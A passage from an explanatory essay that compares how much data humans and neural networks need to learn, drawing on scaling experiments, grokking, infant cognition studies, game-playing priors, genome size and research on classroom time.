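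Weight decay reduces overfitting by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step, perhaps by 0.01% with ordinary settings. Patterns that recur throughout the text repeatedly counteract this shrinkage in the relevant parameters, while a detail that occurs only once does so much less. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest networks was more than 30 times the usual one, or about 0.3% per step. With this change, larger networks were consistently better, even at 140 times the recommended number of parameters for the amount of text.

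Training several networks and averaging their predictions helped even more. The networks started with different random parameters and were trained on the text in different orders, so their mistakes differed somewhat and partly cancelled out. Three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the team's estimate for a single network of unlimited size. Groups did best when each network had overfitted a little, probably because the networks had learned different patterns.

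The table shows how much less text each method needs than a standard network whose size and number of passes the team had already tuned:

| Method | Saving of text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One network of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Trained |
| One network of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times | Trained |
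| Unlimited networks of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The team also tried larger collections of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the savings were similar. The method requires much more computation. Training five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, each of which reads 200 million tokens 16 times, takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 11,000 times as much as training a compute-optimal network for that amount of text. The final network can be much smaller, though. A single network of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement when it learned from both the original text and text written by eight networks of the same size.

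A separate experiment on mathematics cut the amount of training data needed 17.5-fold. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens and combined averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2% for one network trained on 73 billion. These networks were copies of a Llama model already trained on a huge amount of text, so the experiment is closer to teaching mathematics to a literate adult than to raising a child. About half the improvement over the original training method at 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches and repeating the data, before the team combined any networks.

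*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling law. Under the revised law, repeating data eventually does harm, and it is better to use the computation for a larger network. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty's coefficient by about 70%, which helps explain why the Stanford team needed so much weight decay.

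These savings are far too small to explain a gap of thousands or millions. If people are a thousand times more data-efficient than current models, a fivefold saving leaves a factor of about 200 unexplained. Multiplying that saving by the sevenfold saving that the Chinchilla formula gives for unlimited parameters would overstate the total, because the two overlap. Even so, the result would be about 37, which leaves a factor of 27 unexplained.

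The gap may be much smaller for predicting text. A person who predicts English at one bit per character has a loss of about 3.1 per token, by the rough conversion in the previous section. Kim and colleagues estimate that their methods could reach a loss of 3.17 at best from 200 million tokens. The two figures are based on different texts and tokens, and reaching 3.17 would require an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, which nobody can train. Still, the similarity suggests that models can come close to people at predicting words from the same amount of language. That would fit the BabyLM results, in which models do well on grammar and badly on everyday knowledge and learning from instructions.

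### Double descent and grokking

Two discoveries show that a learner with far more parameters than data can still generalise, although ordinary statistical reasoning implies that it should only memorise its data.

Suppose a program has 20 examples whose answers are pure noise, with a variance of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the best prediction is always zero. We give the program some irrelevant random measurements for each example, with one parameter per measurement, and let it fit the answers as closely as it can. When many sets of parameters fit perfectly, it uses the set with the smallest values. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the average squared error that the program adds to its predictions on new examples is p/(19 − p) for p parameters when p is below 19, and 20/(p − 21) when p is above 21:

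| Parameters | Added error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 18 |
| 22 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

The error is highest when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples. The program then has hardly any choice about how to fit the noise, and it often needs huge parameter values, which make its predictions for new examples wildly inaccurate. With 2,000 parameters, the program still memorises all 20 answers exactly, but it can spread the noise over many parameters with tiny values, whose effects mostly cancel out.

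Real tasks contain a pattern as well as noise, so as a model grows, its error usually falls at first as it captures the pattern, then rises to a peak and falls again. Researchers call this double descent and have found it in several kinds of network, including transformers. Enough weight decay can remove the peak, which agrees with the steady improvement that Kim and colleagues saw in larger networks. The brain, with 10¹⁴ synapses and perhaps 10⁹ data points, would be far beyond the peak. Having many more synapses than data would then do it little harm, but the example doesn't show that the extra synapses would help.

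Grokking is an improvement on unseen problems that comes with longer training instead of a larger network. Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) taught a small transformer arithmetic with numbers that start again at zero after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. In this system 50 + 60 is 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. In one experiment, they trained the network on half of all possible division problems. Within a thousand steps it answered nearly all of these correctly, but it did little better than chance on the rest. They kept training it, and after about a million steps it answered nearly all the other problems correctly too.

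The network had more than enough parameters to memorise its training answers. Half the table is about 4,700 answers of 6.6 bits each, or 31,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, fewer than 10,000 parameters could store it, and the network had about 400,000. The usual explanation for the later improvement is that a general rule can produce all the answers with smaller parameter values than a memorised list. Weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, which gradually moves the network towards the rule even after it has stopped making mistakes on its training problems.

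### A brain-sized network with a child's data

Gwern Branwen connects these discoveries with the brain in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He asks why large models still need trillions of tokens when, in narrow comparisons such as BabyLM and the chick study, artificial networks learn about as well from small amounts of data as people or animals do. He doesn't think children get by with less data by choosing what to learn, because they often choose badly. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and he once spent weeks making Mario jump into the same pit to hear the sound effect.

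Branwen argues that brains generalise well because they have vastly more parameters than their data require and train at a very high learning rate, which means that the parameters change a lot at each step. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the network's parameters as a position on it. With small steps, training settles into the nearest valley. This valley is often narrow, meaning that the network has memorised its data and any small change to its parameters would raise the loss sharply. Large steps throw the network out of narrow valleys, which Branwen calls catapulting. It can then stay only in a wide valley, where the exact parameter values matter less and the network is more likely to have learned a general rule. He thinks that having so many parameters helps because it provides smooth paths between valleys.

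A learner of this kind would forget most of what it encountered and perform badly until late in training. Branwen thinks this could explain why people remember so little of their early childhood, and why children develop in stages and make strange mistakes. Sleep might shrink synapses that have grown during the day, much as weight decay shrinks the weights in a neural network. He rates the whole proposal "unlikely".

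The full test would be to train a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of very varied text, with a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles. If he is right, the network would do poorly for a long time and then suddenly improve at many skills. By the end, it should be good at hard problems and difficult to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

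This would need surprisingly little computation. One pass of 133 million tokens through 10¹⁴ parameters would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the parameters alone would fill about 200 terabytes and training would need several times that much memory. Finding the right settings would also take many attempts.

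Branwen therefore suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, which a collection of memorised tricks is not enough to solve, and try different training methods on small models. A successful method would have to change the exponent in the scaling law, so that the error fell faster as the models grew, and not just lower the error by a constant factor. Researchers could then look inside the network to see whether it had learned a real procedure for arithmetic. He also proposes training a small image classifier in the same way, because no other leading theory of adversarial examples predicts that a small network could resist them merely from longer training with an unusual learning rate.

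Branwen admits that it isn't obvious how to apply grokking to a large language model. Grokking is best established in small tasks with an exact rule, but much of language consists of arbitrary facts, such as the names of capital cities, which nobody can work out from a rule. He expects a catapulted network to be poor at such facts, as people are, so early experiments could look like failures on ordinary tests even if he is right. A sceptic could therefore never be sure that a disappointing network had trained for long enough. The arithmetic test is better because it has a clear criterion for success.

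A broader objection is that the brain may not resemble a huge language model. Byrnes grants that the brain's size could in principle explain both its data efficiency and the shortcomings of current AI. He rejects this explanation because brains differ from language models in many other ways. Brains never stop learning, they plan with a world model, and their small cortical circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer. If he is right, making transformers larger and changing their learning rate would not produce human-like learning.

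Branwen wrote that there was essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large ones. He cites *Pre-training under infinite compute* as consistent with his proposal because it also combines very large networks with heavy regularisation and many passes through a little text. But its results support the proposal only weakly. The loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, with no sudden drop, and the extrapolated benefit of size soon levelled off. The largest networks also worked best with a lower learning rate than the smallest ones. Kim and colleagues used a single learning-rate cycle and networks about 70,000 times smaller than one with 100 trillion parameters, so they did not test Branwen's central idea that a much larger network could reach a different kind of solution at a high learning rate.

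## What children know before formal study, and where it comes from

Most of the networks in the previous section started with random parameters. A person starts a school lesson, a new video game or a driving course with years of experience and whatever evolution has supplied. If these account for most of what the person needs to know, the few hours spent learning the task are a poor measure of how efficiently the brain learns, and the years before formal study are not wasted.

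### The hours before school

The reader who objected to Forethought's sentence about the brain thought that children spend at least 10% of their first decade building a world model. A decade has about 87,700 hours, so 10% is about 8,800. If we take LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours by age four and assume 13.5 waking hours a day after that, a child is awake for about 46,000 hours before turning ten. The reader's minimum is therefore nearly a fifth of that waking time, and slightly more than all the waking hours of the first two years.

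Later study depends on what children learn in those hours. A ten-year-old who reads in a textbook that a ball speeds up as it rolls downhill already knows what balls and hills are, that the ball will keep its shape, and that it won't pass through the fence at the bottom, so none of this needs to be explained in the textbook.

Much of this learning looks like idle play. Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) filmed children aged 12 to 19 months during free play and found that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, they would take about 14,000 steps in six hours, over changing surfaces and around furniture, without an adult directing them.

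In some societies, children learn nearly everything this way. The anthropologist Karen Kramer reports in *What Industrial Societies Get Wrong About Childhood*, published in Sapiens, that Maya children under 16 in a farming village in Mexico receive about 1.8 minutes of instruction a day from adults. Over sixteen years that adds up to 175 hours, less than an American child in the early 2000s spent on school and homework in five weeks. Children among the Pumé, hunter-gatherers in Venezuela, receive less than a minute a day. Pumé girls learn the basics of weaving by taking apart discarded baskets and putting them back together. Kramer thinks adults are still the best teachers of factual knowledge in a technological economy. Her examples are mostly of practical and social skills, and nobody has reported children learning algebra from one another in the same way.

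### What babies expect of objects

Babies can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long babies look at a scene. A baby gradually loses interest in a repeated scene and looks longer when something new or surprising happens.

Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, apparently because they had assumed that the visible ends belonged to one object. In a similar test by Alan Slater and colleagues (1990), newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only two pieces. The expectation that the ends are connected therefore develops after birth, through learning or the maturing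 of the visual system.

Other animals may need less time. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara (1995) raised chicks with a partly hidden triangle. At only a few days old, the chicks preferred a complete triangle to one with the hidden part missing.

Five-month-olds also seem to know that a hidden object still exists. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985), babies watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. The researchers then put a box in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it kept going, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer when it kept going. Critics later pointed out that the babies had already been watching the screen make this full swing, and that babies may prefer to look at something familiar until they lose interest in it. Other experiments don't have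 this problem, but it is a good reason not to rely on any single result based on looking times.

### Finding words in two minutes

Spoken words run together, so a baby has to work out where one ends and the next begins. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) tested whether eight-month-olds could do this from the order of the syllables alone. They made up four words, including *golabu* and *bidaku*, and had a speech synthesiser repeat them in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and without pauses. No word came twice in a row.

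Within a word, the next syllable was certain. For example, *la* always followed *go*. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of only one third. A learner who tracked these probabilities could place a word boundary wherever the probability dropped.

The researchers then played the babies both the made-up words and sequences that joined the end of one word to the start of another. The 24 babies listened to the words for an average of 6.8 seconds and to the other sequences for 7.6. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it suggests that the babies found the joined sequences less familiar than the words, even though they had heard each word only 45 times.

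A language with four words is far simpler than English, and recognising a sequence of sounds is only a first step towards knowing what it means. But the experiment shows that babies can learn about language from speech that no one has arranged as a lesson.

### Surprise and repetition

A learner who can choose what to observe may need far less data than one who can't. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1,024 and a light comes on above some unknown setting. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds that setting in ten tries, because each try halves the range. Someone who sees only random settings needs to see on the order of a thousand.

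Babies seem to seek out useful information. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed eleven-month-olds a ball rolling towards a wall. Some babies saw the wall stop the ball, while others saw the ball appear to pass through it. The researchers then showed the babies that the ball made a particular sound. Only those who had seen the impossible event learned this. When they could play with the ball, they preferred it to a new toy and often banged it, as if to check that it was solid. Babies who had seen a toy appear to float in the air were more likely to drop it. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that babies of seven and eight months looked away soonest from events that were either very predictable or very surprising, which would keep their attention on things they could learn from.

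Branwen doubts that such choices explain much. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he grants that active learning could in theory account for the whole gap in data between people and machines, but his examples of children repeating the same video or sound effect are hard to reconcile with efficient exploration. He adds that children playing a new game seem to act largely at random, and that an adult would learn much faster by planning. There is some evidence for this. When 105 American children between one and twelve played a touchscreen game, the toddlers explored less broadly and efficiently than the older children.

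Repetition can be useful, though. Jessica Horst and colleagues (2011) read stories containing made-up words to three-year-olds. Some children heard the same stories repeatedly, while others heard different stories that contained the new words just as often. The children who heard the same stories remembered the words much better. Once a child knows the plot, they can pay more attention to an unfamiliar word. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* argues more generally that seeing the same things over long periods teaches a learner what matters and what can safely be ignored.

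Babies also see a lot of repetition. Elizabeth Clerkin and colleagues (2017) used head-mounted cameras to record the mealtimes of babies eight to ten months old. A few objects appeared very often and most appeared rarely, and the common ones tended to be those children learn to name first. One of Clerkin's co-authors, the psychologist Linda Smith, has a theory that bursts of similar events separated by quiet periods help children form lasting memories of things that happen only once, which Lucy Smith (2024) describes in *NeurIPS2023 invited talk*. Linda Smith also thinks children learn quickly from little data partly because their own movements create the data, but she presents this as a subject for further research.

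None of this can justify jumping into the same pit for the five-thousandth time. Branwen's examples show that children often choose their experiences badly, which weakens active learning as an explanation of human data efficiency, but they don't show that children learn little in their early years. If anything, a child who wastes weeks and still builds a good world model must learn a great deal in the remaining time. The wasted weeks also support Forethought's view that people are undertrained in content, since better-chosen experiences could have replaced them.

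### Learning to drive

Patel's teenager, who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, shows how much the comparison depends on earlier experience. Twenty hours is on the low side. In Britain, people who pass the driving test have typically had about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of other practice. If children over ten are awake for 15 hours a day, a sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 78,000 hours. That is over 3,000 times as long as the driving practice, if we take 25 hours as a compromise figure for the bare minimum.

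Tesla's customers have supervised its driving software for about 10 billion miles. At 30 miles an hour, this is about 330 million hours, which is 13 million times the teenager's practice but only about 4,000 times the teenager's waking life. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, or 6.7 million hours, which is about 270,000 times the practice but only 85 times the waking life. These counts are crude, because companies don't train on every mile and Waymo also uses billions of simulated ones. Still, measured in orders of magnitude, including the teenager's earlier experience closes about half of the gap with Tesla and nearly two-thirds of the gap with Waymo.

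People can learn to drive without having evolved to handle steering wheels and traffic lights, because by sixteen they can already judge distances and speeds, follow several moving objects and guess what a pedestrian is about to do. Many have also spent thousands of hours as passengers.

An experiment with rats suggests that experience unrelated to driving can help with learning to drive. Elizabeth Crawford and colleagues (2020) taught rats to drive a small electric car towards a food reward by touching metal bars. Rats that had lived in a large enclosure full of changing objects learned better than rats from ordinary laboratory cages. The groups were very small, so the result is only suggestive.

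Steven Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data, but he thinks the example still shows that an algorithm is missing. As far as he knows, no existing program could spend the equivalent of 18 years in simulated worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one could, a company would have built it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The person he was debating gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. That program would need more than a thousand times as much memory as the computer in a Tesla. Even under this optimistic guess, it would get hundreds of times more driving practice than a teenager does, so it would not meet Byrnes's challenge.

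Self-driving cars also have to meet a higher standard than the teenager. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, while a company needs its cars to be safer than an average adult driver. Companies use some of their extra data to prepare the cars for rare dangers that a new driver hasn't learned to handle.

### A game without familiar objects

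Researchers can't easily measure what sixteen years of experience contribute to driving, because they can't remove that experience. With a video game, they can approximate removing it by making the player's knowledge useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They changed the pictures while keeping the layout, rules and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

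| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 |
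| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues above are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Without any visual clues, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

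The altered versions might have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven program on a smaller version of the game. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the empty space did not significantly affect its performance. It slowed down only when platforms no longer looked like other platforms and ladders no longer looked like other ladders, and then it needed nearly twice as many moves. Its convolutional network has a built-in assumption that similar-looking things are similar.

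The most general knowledge was the most useful. Hiding which things were objects hurt players more than hiding that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues noticed that the order of importance matched the order in which babies acquire the knowledge. According to the research they cite, babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The study tested only a few kinds of knowledge in one game, so the match could be a coincidence.

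The game also provides a rough test of how much of the human advantage comes from prior knowledge. The program needed about 4 million inputs to finish a simpler game from the same experiments, in which people made about 3,250 inputs a minute. Without visual clues, people were about eleven times slower and took 20 minutes to finish the larger game. At the same input rate, that comes to 65,000 inputs, about a sixtieth of what the program needed for the simpler game. These people still had some useful knowledge, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves the character left and that games have a goal. The program was also far less data-efficient than the best now available.

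Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made another game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and gave a program, EMPA, some of the knowledge that people bring to games. They built in the assumptions that the world consists of objects of various kinds, that objects of the same kind always behave in the same way, and that some objects pursue goals. They also built in the assumption that events such as one object pushing, destroying or picking up another happen only when the two touch.

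EMPA has to infer which particular rules apply. In effect, it keeps track of a large set of possible games and gives more weight to those that fit what has happened so far. To learn more, it plans a route to a kind of object it hasn't yet touched. It then uses its best description of the game to simulate the results of different moves.

With ten kinds of object, EMPA can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, but 125 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could pick out any one of them. A network that starts with a million random parameters could behave in vastly more ways. Nearly all of these make no sense in any game, and the network needs data to rule them out.

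The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, so the people couldn't recognise keys or monsters. The measure of efficiency combined the share of levels completed with the number completed per move. EMPA did better than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79. DDQN, a program that learns which moves pay off without building a model of the game, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, players push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 moves, whereas DDQN needed 250,000 for the first two and never finished the rest.

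A model of the rules also helps when the goal changes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that someone who plays the Atari game Frostbite well could pursue a completely new goal with little or no extra practice. Tsividis and colleagues give the example of a child who decides to lose as quickly as possible. A program that has learned only which moves earn points would have to start learning again.

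These results show that strong assumptions can produce human-like data efficiency without a mysterious learning algorithm, but not that people learn this way. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, while people have to find the objects on a screen. The games were also written in the same language EMPA uses for its guesses, so a correct description was nearly always among its options. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work as well without such advantages. They also leave open how much people's assumptions come from evolution, childhood or culture.

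### What fits in a genome

If evolution supplied these assumptions, we must inherit them through the genome, the complete set of a person's DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so even if the whole genome described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

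In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this mismatch to argue against the idea that evolution did the equivalent of training a language model. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, so a genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, couldn't hold them. His figure is correct for a text file that uses a whole byte per letter but four times too high as a measure of information, so correcting it strengthens his point.

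The neuroscientist Anthony Zador described the same limit in 2019 as a "genomic bottleneck". Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, over 600,000 times the size of the genome. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would take up less than a thousandth of its genome.

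The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram of one. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its ten nearest neighbours" would determine ten million connections among a million neurons, while a list of those connections would take about 200 million bits. Zador argued that the bottleneck forces evolution to find general rules, much as weight decay discourages a network from memorising details. Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested this idea in 2024 by compressing the connections of trained artificial networks into sets of rules. For several kinds of network, the rules were orders of magnitude smaller than the original connections, and the networks grown from them sometimes performed nearly as well without any training as the originals did after training.

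Patel thinks evolution instead found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings such as how strongly each experience changes the connections between neurons, while loss functions determine what the brain treats as an error or a reward. Both could fit easily into a genome. For example, a newborn's tendency to follow face-like patterns needs only a crude template, but it gives the baby thousands of hours of practice with faces.

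This is a strong argument against inherited knowledge of particular facts, such as the meanings of words. It is much weaker against inherited assumptions, which can greatly reduce the data a learner needs without taking up much space. For example, the instruction to reuse the edge-detecting filter from the second section across a whole picture takes only a line or two of code. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact would likewise fit in a small fraction of a genome.

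Patel also argues that evolution couldn't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but he says developers have to hire hundreds of experts to teach new skills to a model already trained on most of the internet. This is a better argument for a difference in learning itself, because both learners start with prior knowledge. The model's general training evidently prepares it less well for new skills than an upbringing prepares a person.

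### Inheriting wiring instead of weights

Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, tested how much a language model could gain by inheriting only its wiring. They began with a network of 124 million weights, which set the strengths of its connections, and trained it on 4 billion tokens. They then removed the weakest 20% of the connections. For the rest, they kept only the sign, positive or negative, and reset every strength to the same value. The next generation started from this wiring and trained on the same dataset. After six generations, about a quarter of the connections remained.

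The final network then spent its "lifetime" learning from 100 million tokens that its ancestors had not seen, about as much language as a child hears by age ten. It predicted text better than a network with all its connections and ordinary random weights that trained on the same tokens, and it did better on tests of common sense and general knowledge. A network with equally sparse but random wiring did worst, so the benefit came from which connections had survived rather than from having fewer of them.

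Kotar and Tuckute also reduced a network of 417 million weights to 109 million in the same way. After a lifetime of 100 million tokens, the reduced network predicted text about as well as the ordinary network of 124 million weights did after 4 billion. Inheritance made up for having one-fortieth of the lifetime data, though the larger starting network may also have helped.

The inherited information was small by the standards of language models. Each possible connection could be absent, positive or negative, and because three-quarters were absent, encoding each possible connection took 1.06 bits on average. The smaller network's wiring would therefore fit into 16 megabytes, compared with 248 megabytes for its full weights.

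These networks inherited about 18,000 times more information per connection than the human genome could provide, since it has only 0.00006 bits per synapse. Their ancestors had also practised the same task on the same kind of web text, whereas human evolution never involved English. And each generation passed on the results of its own learning, which animals can't do through their genes. Kotar and Tuckute say they aren't copying the process of evolution. Their experiment shows that wiring without weights can be a valuable prior, but not that a prior small enough for a genome would save as much data.

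### Have the first two years reached an evolutionary optimum?

The reader in the Forethought discussion made the bolder claim that evolution has had long enough to bring the first year or two of human learning close to equilibrium. The reader cited a comparison of young children with chimpanzees in anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. If both learn much the same things about the physical world, this learning is probably older than the split between the two species, more than six million years ago, and natural selection has had plenty of time to refine it.

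In the best-known comparison, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests of space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%. On social tests, such as learning from a demonstration or following a gaze, the children scored about 74% and the chimpanzees 36%.

Another participant distrusted Henrich's account and complained that the study behind it had compared the best chimpanzees with ordinary people. Herrmann and colleagues' study tested a large number of chimpanzees living in sanctuaries, so the complaint doesn't fit it. The complaint does fit another study Henrich discusses, in which a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at remembering the positions of briefly displayed numbers. Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. Later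 researchers found that people could match him after similar practice.

Even the better study gives only limited support to the reader's view. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, so most had been learning for much longer than the children. Equal scores at such different ages don't show that the two species learn at the same rate. The children were also far ahead on the social tests, which suggests that some important early learning has changed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

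Equilibrium would mean only that no mutation likely to arise would leave an animal with more surviving offspring. A better learning method could still exist, but it might require many changes at once, each harmful on its own, or it might use too much energy. An engineer can make all the changes together and supply the extra energy.

Branwen thinks the evidence points away from a near-perfect human design. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he notes that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby can't crawl for more than 5,000 hours. He also asks why ravens and parrots are so clever with such small brains if primate brains are so well tuned. The delay in crawling may have a simpler explanation. Martin Garwicz and colleagues (2009) compared 24 mammals and found that the time from conception to walking depends mostly on adult brain size. Humans fit this pattern,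 so they start late largely because they have large brains and are born early in their development. The birds are better evidence, because they show that natural selection has produced more compact designs elsewhere.

Branwen also argues that children have no special talent for languages, because a serious adult student wouldn't need 18 years to become fluent. But the adult already has one language and a detailed model of the world, so the comparison isn't a fair test of how well a baby learns from scratch.

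A more direct test is to give babies extra training and see if they learn sooner. Philip Zelazo and colleagues (1972) had parents exercise their babies' stepping reflex every day for roughly the first two months of life. These babies walked at about 10 months, compared with about 12 for babies given no special exercise, although each group had only a few babies. Judy DeLoache and colleagues (2010) gave families a popular video meant to teach words to babies of 12 to 18 months. After four weeks of regular viewing, the babies knew no more of the words than babies who had never seen it. Babies whose parents instead tried to teach them the words in everyday life did best.

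The small gains suggest that parents can't make learning in the first two years several times more efficient with the methods tried so far. But these experiments changed only what babies experienced, not how their brains learn, so they can't show how much a better learning algorithm would help.

Whether the early years can be improved matters a great deal for the total, as a simple calculation shows. On the earlier assumptions, plus 16 waking hours a day from the age of sixteen, a person is awake for about 160,000 hours by the age of thirty. About 21,000 of those come before the fifth birthday. Suppose that all later learning became 100 times as efficient and the early years stayed as they are. The total would fall to

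21,000 + 139,000/100 ≈ 22,400 hours

which is only a sevenfold reduction. If just the first two years were fixed, at about 7,700 hours, and everything afterwards took no time at all, the reduction would still be only about 21-fold. The co-author had asked whether learning from the age of five or six could become orders of magnitude more efficient. The reader could have agreed and still held that a whole upbringing couldn't, unless someone also found a much faster way to learn what babies learn.

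## How much more focused study could teach

The calculation above supposed that all learning after age five could become 100 times as efficient. Forethought's remark that people spend little of their time on academic learning suggests that more and better teaching is one way to improve learning. Schools have tried both for over a century, so we have some idea of how much each achieves.

### Hours in the classroom

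The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts the hours of lessons its members' schools must provide. According to the OECD's *How much time do students spend in the classroom?*, the average in 2025 was 7,642 compulsory hours over nine years, from about age six to fifteen. The total ranged from 5,304 hours in Poland to 11,000 in Australia. Primary schools averaged 804 hours a year over 186 days, or about 4.3 hours a day.

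If children sleep as much as the previous section assumed, they are awake for about 47,000 hours between the ages of six and fifteen. Compulsory lessons take up about 16% of that time. Reading, writing, literature and mathematics together take up about 2,700 hours, or 6%.

Karrie Godwin and colleagues (2016) found that pupils in American primary schools were off task for more than a quarter of the time they were observed. At that rate, 7,642 hours of lessons contain about 5,500 hours of attention. A Californian study in the 1970s used a stricter definition and found that seven-year-olds spent about an hour and a half a day engaged in academic work, and ten-year-olds just under two hours. That comes to between 2,500 and 3,200 hours over nine years. Matthew Kraft and Manuel Monti-Nussbaum (2021) estimated that interruptions such as announcements, visitors and late arrivals also take 10 to 20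 days of teaching a year from a typical classroom in Providence, Rhode Island.

Forethought is therefore right that focused academic learning takes up a small fraction of people's time, even with some homework added. But the same figures imply a limit on what extra hours could achieve. A child who studied attentively for every waking hour from six to fifteen would get about 9 times as much focused study on the first estimate, and up to 19 times as much on the stricter one. That is an increase of about one order of magnitude, and it would leave no time for meals, friends or play.

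There is much more room to increase training in any single skill. Someone who has had 100 hours of music lessons could have had 10,000 if they had given up other subjects.

### An extra year of school

People who stay in education longer get higher scores on intelligence tests, but this is partly because children with high scores tend to stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies that tried to separate cause from effect. The studies covered 615,812 people and used three designs:

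| Comparison | Average age when tested | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier scores but different amounts of education | 63 | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 |

IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. The estimates averaged 3.4 points.

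The 5.2-point figure needs the most caution. None of the studies behind it checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood, and the gain was larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8). The smallest figure might still be too high, because an earlier test score is an imperfect measure of ability. If two people both scored 110 but one is actually more able, that person is more likely to go to university and to score higher later, so university will seem to have caused the difference. Allowing for such errors reduces the apparent benefit of higher education, according to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*.

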